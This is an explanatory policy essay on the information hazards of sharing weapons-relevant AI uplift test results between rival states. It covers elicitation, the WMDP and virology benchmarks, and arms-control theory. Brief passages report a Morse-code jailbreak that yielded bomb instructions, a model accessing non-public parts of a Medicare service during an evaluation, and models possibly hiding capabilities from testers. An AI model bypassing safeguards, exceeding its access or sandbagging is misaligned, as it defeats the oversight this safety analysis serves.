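# Information Hazards of Exchanging Weapons-Relevant AI Test Results Between Rival States

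## What AI weapons tests are and what states now exchange about them

AI developers and a few governments test whether advanced AI models could help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The developer usually runs these tests before releasing a model, sometimes a government institute also runs its own, and the public gets a summary. Suppose the United States wanted to convince China, or China the United States, that its models give terrorists no help with weapons. Rivals give little weight to each other's bare assurances, so the state would have to describe how it tested the models. That description could reveal weapons knowledge, what the state's biodefence planners fear, or how strong its best models are.

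### Uplift and how testers measure it

*Uplift* is the extra ability that an AI model gives a person trying to cause harm, compared with the other tools that person has. A model gives almost no uplift by reciting a textbook the person already owns, but it may give a great deal by telling a beginner why the last attempt failed. Because uplift is a comparison, every uplift test needs a baseline, which is usually a person with a search engine and a library.

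Testers use four methods, and piano tuning, a harmless skill, shows how they differ. Books cover much of it, but some of the skill comes only with practice, and a novice with a manual tends to get stuck.

A question set is the cheapest method. The tester writes 200 questions about string tension and slipping pins, marks the model's replies against reference answers, and compares its score with that of professional tuners. Anyone can rerun the test on newer models. However, a high score shows only that the model can supply correct information, not whether a beginner could use it.

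In an expert red-team exercise, specialists play the attacker. A few professional tuners pose as novices, spend several days talking to the model, and judge whether its advice would get a real novice past the points where novices usually get stuck. They notice things that no question set would catch, but their judgement is hard to reproduce because a different group might lead the model to different answers.

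In an agent task, the model does a piece of work instead of answering questions about it. For example, the tester might supply a recording of an out-of-tune piano and some audio software, ask for a complete tuning plan, and score the plan.

A trial with human participants comes closest to measuring uplift itself. Suppose a tester recruits 60 people who have never tuned a piano and randomly assigns half to use the model and the internet, and half to use the internet alone. After a week, a judge who doesn't know which group each person was in decides whether their piano is in tune. If 12 of the 30 people with the model succeed (40%) and 9 of the 30 without it do (30%), the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +34 points, so the result is consistent both with a useless model and with one that doubles a novice's chances.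 The tester would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference.

The result a state would most like to send its rival is a *no-uplift finding*, a report that a model gives no meaningful uplift in a stated field. The tester in the piano trial could honestly report one because the difference is not statistically significant, but a sceptic could fairly reply that the trial was too small to detect any uplift.

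A second doubt is whether the tester tried hard enough. Models perform better when the tester writes good prompts, allows many attempts, supplies software tools or removes the refusals that the developer trained into the model. These techniques are called *elicitation*, and a tester who skimps on them gets a more reassuring result than the model's abilities justify.

### What a tester could hand over

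After a test, the tester holds several kinds of information that differ greatly in sensitivity. The *test material* is the most detailed. It includes the questions, reference answers, grading rules, transcripts of the model's output, and threat models, which are the tester's assumptions about who might attempt what and where they would need help. The elicitation methods come next. Item-level results show how the model did on each question or task (it failed on slipping pins and passed on string tension). Aggregate scores combine those results into totals, such as 71% overall. The verdict is the least detailed, either a pass or fail or a sentence stating that the model stays below some threshold. A state could send all of this to a rival, or it could send only the totals and the verdict, which is called aggregate-only reporting.

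Sending some test results creates an *information hazard*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in "Information Hazards" (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors. It also does not settle whether to publish, because hazardous information can still be worth releasing if the benefit is large enough.

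Of the many types of information hazard Bostrom lists, only three bear on AI weapons tests. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Reference answers in a weapons question set may be data hazards. An *idea hazard* comes from a general notion that is harmful even without the details, because a capable reader can fill them in. A threat model can be an idea hazard even if it contains no technical data. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to information that is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary does not know which are the most promising, so a defender who visibly worries about one of them makes the adversary's search easier. By that logic, even the list of topics in a test could help an adversary.

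### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that ties safeguards to weapons-relevant test results, and each publishes a summary of results when it releases a major model.

In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does this work. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the UK's science and technology ministry and also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Both test private developers' models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release, and their tests cover biological and chemical risks.

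China divides this work among several organisations. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which serves as China's counterpart to foreign institutes. Later that year, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published risk evaluations that included biological and chemical questions. Both sides therefore have people who could compare results.

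Each side can also test some of the other's models without asking. Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in 2025, concentrating on performance, security and censorship. Neither side can test the other's closed or unreleased models this way.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

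The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology exports, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks under Biden.

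The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* described both governments as worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Uplift tests measure that danger, and it was about the most natural topic for comparing results, but the two governments pursued something else.

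On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session of the AI dialogue was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. The talks therefore sat with economic officials, who work at some distance from the people who run uplift tests.

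Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit later that week. Their governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In the American account, carried by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders had agreed on that term, but China's foreign ministry kept calling it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

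Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November is the closest either government has come to addressing testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". "Best practices" could mean anything from advice on keeping test records to elicitation methods, which are among the more sensitive things a tester has, but it does not naturally mean test results. This was also only an American expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary had not listed pre-release checks as a work area.

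The incident channel is hardly better defined. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Lim and Kok (2026) interviewed Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. He saw an advantage in the modest design because the two sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities and can leave strategic trust for later. But earlier communication lines between the two capitals have not always worked. Lim and Kok recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

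An alert channel might still carry information about tests by accident. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a similar exercise reached a Chinese system, an honest alert to Beijing would have to include something about what the developer was running and what the model managed to do.

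Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the same summit, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global AI rules.

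UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese newspaper group, gave the date of the dialogue's November round as the 27th. No other outlet appears to have confirmed that date, and no public account describes what the round produced or even confirms that it took place. A few days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the columnist Gilad Abiri was still proposing that the two sides next discuss the duties developers must meet before they release a system.

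Nothing the two governments have made public provides for exchanging test results, whether as full test material or as a one-line verdict. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, thought cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might hold back even that. One cause of the distrust is a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of it, and Lim and Kok noted that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the charge groundless. The transcripts in an uplift test are also model outputs. There would be far too few of them to train a competing model, but an official who has just signed such an accusation would probably be reluctant to approve their export.

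### How allies test together

Allies, by contrast, have set up a network. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

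Its members run joint tests, but on less sensitive subjects than weapons. In their first exercise, they tested an open-weight model from Meta on general knowledge, faithfulness to a source text and performance in several languages. They wanted to see whether institutes running the same test would get the same result, and found that small differences in set-up can change the scores. Later exercises covered fraud and the leaking of sensitive data.

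The public examples of joint testing on weapons-relevant skills come from just two of the ten, the American and British institutes. They signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024. That autumn and winter they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological capabilities, and published joint reports. Britain and the United States already had the clearances, the legal authority and the habit of sharing such information, because they have exchanged classified nuclear weapons information since 1958 under a treaty that has no equivalent between the United States and China.

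## Why proving harmlessness seems to require disclosure

Britain and the United States can compare biological test results because they settled long ago how to show each other secrets. Rivals have no such arrangement, and a short argument suggests that they cannot exchange a useful no-uplift finding without one:

1. A no-uplift finding is only as strong as the test behind it.
2. A rival can judge the test only by seeing it.
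3. Seeing the test gives the rival hazardous or strategically useful information.
4. So a finding that convinces the rival is hazardous to send, and a finding that is safe to send does not convince.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second and third are true of most tests today, but states could make arrangements under which those two premises would be false. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow.

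### A finding is only as strong as its test

Nobody can test weapons uplift directly by letting would-be attackers use a model to build weapons, so every uplift test measures a proxy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam on the relevant science, used as a proxy for an amateur's attempt to build a biological weapon. Developers allow for the difference between the proxy and the real threat with a safety buffer, setting the alert threshold below the level of ability they fear.

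Stand-ins are less reliable for showing that a model is harmless than for showing that it is dangerous. A model that gives dangerous help during a test is capable of giving it, but one that gives none may be incapable, or the tester may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release. A tester who asked only in plain English could have honestly reported that the system gave no such instructions.

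Even a developer with full access to its own tests can be unsure whether its model is dangerous. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes how Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. A foreign government that sees only some of what Anthropic had, which included the questions, the transcripts and the model itself, should not expect to be more certain.

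*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues for more demanding tests, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for clear controls and realistic conditions. These improvements would strengthen the finding, but they would not make premise 1 any less true.

Premise 1 fails only when the rival has evidence independent of the test. For example, Washington has little need for a Chinese report on an open-weight model, which it can test itself. A model far weaker than ones the rival has already examined might need no test at all. Neither exception helps much with a closed frontier model, which is presumably the kind that worries a rival most.

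### How much a pass tells the rival

In a hypothetical case, State A tells State B that its new model has passed an uplift test, meaning the test found no uplift. B previously thought there was a 30% chance that the model gives real uplift. A harmless model passes this test 95% of the time and triggers a false alarm the other 5%. B's new estimate should depend on how often a dangerous model would also pass.

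Imagine 1,000 models like A's, of which 300 are dangerous and 700 harmless. Of the harmless ones, 665 pass. If the test misses only 10% of dangerous models, 30 of those pass as well. So 695 models pass and 30 of them are dangerous, which is about 4%. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.695 ≈ 4.3%

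| What B believes about the test | Dangerous models that pass, out of 300 | Harmless models that pass, out of 700 | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses 10% of dangerous models | 30 | 665 | 4.3% |
| It misses half of them | 150 | 665 | 18.4% |
| It is empty, and passes dangerous and harmless models equally often | 285 | 665 | 30% |

A's model and A's message are the same in every row, and only B's opinion of the test differs. The damage can be serious even if B only suspects that the test is empty. If B thinks the test is probably the good one but sees a 10% chance that it is empty, a pass leaves B's estimate at about 8%, nearly double the 4% that A was hoping for. If B thinks the two are equally likely, the estimate is about 19%, slightly higher than if B knew that the test misses half of all dangerous models.

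B's initial level of suspicion also matters. If B started at 5%, even the test that misses half would lower its estimate to about 3%, which B might accept. The dilemma is therefore worst between states that already suspect each other.

B must also decide whether 4% is low enough, which it cannot settle by arithmetic. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than from seismology. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

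### Whether the rival has to see the test

The calculation requires the test's miss rate and false-alarm rate, but none of its questions. Strictly speaking, premise 2 is therefore false, because B has to know how well the test works, and reading the test is just the usual way to find out.

Disclosure is the usual way to prove harmlessness because developers' published summaries leave out too much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests because current reports often don't give outsiders enough information to vouch for a test's quality. In Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, the model came in below the company's risk threshold of a fivefold uplift, but *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* repeats a complaint from the research group Epoch AI that it is unclear where the threshold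 came from. Without knowing why the threshold is five rather than two, a reader can't judge how reassuring a result below it is.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal from a partial account. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. That danger is unrelated to weapons uplift, but the reviewers, much like State B, had to judge a claim of inability from outside. They could not establish whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools and memory attached to it, and they had to write their own definition of "severe harm" because DeepMind had not given one. Yet they found real faults from the text alone. For one step, DeepMind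 cited "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper.

This helps B less than it might seem. A partial account can show that a test is bad, because one broken step is enough to make it bad. But to conclude that a test is good, B would have to know that nothing important is wrong with the parts A left out.

A third party could vouch for those parts. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a central technical body require tests, tell member governments which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results. B would then have to trust that body instead of A. Hardware and cryptographic tools might also help with verification. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they can already support credible claims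 about data without revealing it, but only on a limited scale and for computations of low sensitivity. The Initiative thinks a scalable system for the most sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort.

Such tools are better at proving that A ran a particular test on a particular model than at proving that the test was good. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists what a verifier would need, including proof that the tester drew out the model's full ability even if the developer or the model itself tried to hide it. It warns that this proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. The miss rate is the number B needs most, but it is also the hardest to certify because it depends on whether the tester drew out that full ability.

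### What else the rival learns

Premise 3 is true of almost any serious test, to some degree. The full test material reveals weapons knowledge, biodefence worries and model strengths, and sharing it would be harmless only if B already knew all of this. But the conclusion follows only if every disclosure that would convince B would also reveal too much for A's safety, and the premises don't establish that.

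Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem in weapons inspections in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to check. Access to bases and factories helps the monitoring state catch cheating, but it also reveals information useful in a war or an arms race. Any deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the monitoring state gets enough access that secret arming would probably be detected, and so isn't worth trying. The security requirement is that it doesn't get so much access that it would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

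If outside surveillance is not enough, the two states can make a deal only when the least access the inspecting state needs (the floor) is no greater than the most the inspected state will accept (the ceiling). The floor does not have to reach perfect monitoring, because the inspected state would lose the benefits of the deal if the other side caught it cheating. Some range of access suits both sides if inspections reveal little besides compliance. But if any increase in access exposes something valuable, the ceiling falls below the floor, and the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. The four-step argument depends on the unstated assumption that uplift tests fit this second case.

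Iraq is the most troubling of Coe and Vaynman's cases because there was nothing for inspectors to find. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to what else the inspectors would have seen. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

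State A could end up in the same position with a harmless model. If it withholds its test material to protect its biodefence planning, B may wrongly conclude that A is hiding a bad result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. A might also withhold its uplift tests because they are thin or amateurish. British officials similarly resisted inspections between the world wars partly because their military stocks had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

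A better-designed inspection can change the balance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at home. In the second round of talks it asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, decided that its military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. These changes led to the 1987 treaty that eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

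Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later examined which technologies are hardest to control in this way, sorting them by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and therefore how much else an inspector would see. Ships are widely used, but a battleship is easy to tell from a civilian ship, so states could verify naval limits from a distance. A nuclear plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, but it is separate from most other military and industrial activity, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much else.

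Biotechnology has neither advantage. Daley points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had reached almost no arms control agreements on technologies that are widely integrated and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection regime. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the same group.

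AI models seem to belong there. Much of what helps a vaccine researcher could also help an attacker, and the model that answers biology questions may also write software and analyse intelligence. An inspector at an AI developer would be close to model weights, algorithms and user data, all of which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats as highly sensitive. However, Vaynman and Volpe were classifying whole technologies. A test is much smaller, and A could write one specially to show B, whereas no government can create a biotechnology industry just to show a rival.

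Coe and Vaynman's model also fits imperfectly because it treats leaked information as a gain for the monitoring state. Reference answers to weapons questions could leak from B to terrorists whom neither government wants to help, so B has its own reasons not to ask for those answers.

Daley, who writes mainly about monitoring the computing power used to train models, expects the dilemma to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. Opponents of the deal use the resulting doubt to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it makes secrets easier to infer from harmless-looking data. Before sending B even a modest test report, A has to consider what B's future systems could extract from it.

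### When the test finds uplift

Suppose instead that A's model fails and A says so. If the test misses 10% of dangerous models, 270 of the 300 dangerous ones fail, along with 35 harmless ones, and B's estimate that the model is dangerous rises from 30% to about 89%. If the test misses half, the estimate still rises to 81%. The gap between the two estimates is 8 percentage points, compared with 14 after a pass, so B has less need to look inside the test. B also has less reason to suspect a lie, because governments seldom invent embarrassing results. But they sometimes have a motive to exaggerate. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a newly armed state wants its rival to know it is armed, because that improves its bargaining position.

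From the message, B learns that A has a model that could help someone build a weapon, and which field it helps in. This gives B a reason to steal the model and shows B's own developers that such a model is possible. Coe and Vaynman cite earlier research showing that a state may conceal its military strength even at the risk of war, because a rival that knew of it would take effective countermeasures. A has similar reasons to keep quiet. But *The Singapore Consensus* says that a country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may want to warn others so that they can reduce it. It adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share, so the warning might have to leave out how A found the problem.

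An honest warning would also make A's later passes more believable, but to give one, A has to tell its rival that one of its models is dangerous. Suppose B thinks A's test is equally likely to be the good one or the empty one. A fail is about six times as likely from the good test as from the empty one, which fails only 5% of models whether or not they are dangerous. After one reported fail, B should be about 86% confident that the test is good. If A then reports a pass for a different model that B thought had a 30% chance of being dangerous, B's estimate falls to about 9%, compared with 19% without the earlier fail.

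## Weapons knowledge contained in the test material

B will probably ask to see the test that A used, whether A reports a pass or a fail. The most obvious danger in sharing it is that the material could help someone make a weapon. How much it would help depends on which parts A hands over and who ends up reading them.

### What each part teaches

A good question set leaves out what anyone can look up and focuses on the points where people get stuck, so the questions are informative even without answers. In the piano example, a beginner who reads a dozen questions about slipping pins learns that pins slip and that tuners have a way to fix them. A weapons question set would show which steps its expert authors think determine success. Another expert could often work out the answers from the questions, but a beginner usually couldn't.

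Reference answers supply the knowledge a beginner lacks, and they are most sensitive when that knowledge is not available elsewhere. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 contains 322 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure or what to do next. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped write the test, describes the relevant knowledge in its post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* as "residing not in textbooks but in lab meetings and hallway conversations". Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1%, so even a specialist could learn a lot from the answer key. Grading rules add a little more, because a rule that deducts most of the marks for one omission shows which mistake ruins the attempt.

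A threat model lists the steps toward a weapon in order. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes one for biology that runs from choosing a threat through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing. This model is deliberately coarse because, the paper states, an open test could not list every area of concern. A government's version would probably be much more detailed and could read like a project plan.

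Testers have the least control over the transcripts, because they choose the questions but not the model's replies. They often remove a model's refusals as part of elicitation, so a transcript can contain output that no ordinary user would get. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) warned that once AI output that simplifies the path to a severe biological threat becomes public, individuals, groups or countries could use it as a blueprint.

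Many of the replies in a transcript will be wrong, which gives some protection. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a score of 48% on the virology test for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and a novice could not tell which of its answers were right. But item-level results mark the correct replies, so anyone who has both the results and the transcript has the answers to roughly half the test. A state that is willing to release one should therefore think hard before releasing the other.

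### The rival government and everyone else

B's government already employs virologists, chemists and weapons specialists who can fill in the rest, so it would learn most from the questions and threat models, and even these may add little to what it could already do. The threat of retaliation may also deter it from using a weapon, since it has cities and an economy to lose. A terrorist group is harder to deter, and because it has few experts, it would gain most from the answers and transcripts.

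*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, recounts how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started a biological weapons programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. His people set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack they had planned, so reading the literature was not enough for them to succeed. Losing test material is more worrying than losing journals because experts have selected it for what is hard to find and hard to do.

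A terrorist group would get A's test material only through a leak, so A has to weigh the certainty of disclosure to B against the possibility of disclosure to everybody else. If the material is 50 times as dangerous in terrorists' hands as in B's, leaks account for more of the danger than B does once the probability of a leak exceeds 2%. If B keeps copies in five offices, and each office has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its copy, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is about 40%, far above that threshold. These figures are invented, but they show how a small annual risk adds up when nobody can take the information back.

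A runs the same kind of risk with its own copies, but it can reduce that risk. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) advised the American institute to build suitable cybersecurity alongside each new method for testing biological models, to reduce information hazards. A can follow that advice at home, but it doesn't control B's computers, contractors or disgruntled employees.

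B is a bigger worry than third parties if it has a secret weapons programme that is stuck on a problem the reference answers solve, because a government can put far more money and people behind a solution than a terrorist group can. Between the United States and China, which both have large biotechnology industries and plenty of experts, third parties are probably the bigger worry. If a smaller rival wants weapons but has few specialists, the rival itself could be the bigger worry.

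### Filtering out the dangerous questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) was an early attempt at a public test of AI models' weapons-relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues released it in 2024 because developers were keeping their own tests of this kind private, which made it hard for outsiders to study the problem. It cost more than $200,000 to develop and contained 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 were on biology, 412 on chemistry and the rest on hacking.

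WMDP uses threat models to develop questions about what an attacker might need to know. The questions are meant to avoid the dangerous knowledge itself by covering its precursors, closely related topics or separate components. WMDP classifies general science as green, knowledge close to a weapon as yellow and the weapon itself as red, and it covers only yellow. By analogy, a tester who wanted to keep the remedy for a piano's slipping tuning pins secret would ask about wood and string tension instead.

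The team then immediately dropped any question that seemed sensitive to experts. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export rules. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that led the project, confirms that the public set leaves out the questions reviewers considered especially hazardous.

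The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and used them to check whether the safe questions it made public were a good substitute for them. It tested two open-weight models before and after applying a technique for removing hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, the removal cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the removal.

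This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the sensitive ones, though it comes from only two models, both small by today's standards. With 122 questions, a score near 65% also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

WMDP is safe to show B, but it can no longer support a no-uplift finding for the models that B worries about. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may or may not be dangerous, so A could reassure B only with a low score. But GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on the biology questions in the original paper, and *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that several models released by April 2025 matched or beat experts on those questions. A's best model would almost certainly score high too.

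### Restricting who sees the questions

The makers of the Virology Capabilities Test kept its hard questions but restricted access to them. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test. Its makers have described it publicly, but the questions go to the major AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic document that TakeOverBench quotes.

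The test has become a common benchmark despite restricted access. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited its tests in documents accompanying major releases or in their risk policies. No Chinese developer is listed. If Washington sent Beijing a score on the virology test, Beijing would know roughly what the test covers but could not run it on a Chinese model for comparison.

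Sample questions might help B interpret A's results. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered these the only tests whose reported results an outsider could clearly interpret, because the makers had usually published example questions. A could likewise send B ten harmless questions out of 322 to show the test's style and difficulty, but B would still have to take A's word that the other 312 were similar.

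Even seeing every question might not settle B's doubts, because SecureBio itself calls it an open question how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk.

### Sorting information by how dangerous it is

WMDP's filter gives each question a yes or a no. A finer scale would let A treat mildly sensitive material differently from the worst. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose one for the data that developers use to train biological AI models. Their scale has five Biosecurity Data Levels, which depend on what a model could learn from the data:

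| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | How variants of potential human pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms |

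Level 0 data would stay completely open, and controls would tighten at each higher level. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want experiments to check whether each type of data gives a model the ability they associate with it.

These levels were not designed for test material and would need some adapting, because the danger in an answer key is mainly what a person could learn from it. But a similar scale would let A share most of an ordinary question set and restrict a small part. However, the questions at the top of the scale are also the most useful for judging whether a model is dangerous. If A sends B only material from the lowest levels, B learns what it could have guessed, that the model knows some biology.

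Some of the proposed controls, such as watermarks, would carry over more easily. A watermark is a hidden identifier that lets officials trace leaked data to its source. A could vary the wording of the questions slightly in each copy, so that a leaked copy would show whose it was. Bloomfield and colleagues want watermarks that are hard to erase and hard to plant as a false flag. Between rivals, the second requirement may matter more, because B would get the blame if A leaked B's copy on purpose or a third country stole and leaked it.

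### Harmless substitutes for dangerous work

A tester can use a *proxy task* to find out whether people can do the work, rather than just whether a model can describe it. A proxy task replaces a dangerous organism or step with a harmless one that needs similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 using AI models and the internet and 76 using the internet alone. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched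 off.

The participants tried five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure an amount of RNA. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task and could try as often as they liked. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

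The organisers made the tasks safe by using harmless materials, including a virus and a laboratory strain of bacteria, neither of which causes disease. They also kept the five tasks unconnected, so completing all of them would not give someone a method for making anything dangerous.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

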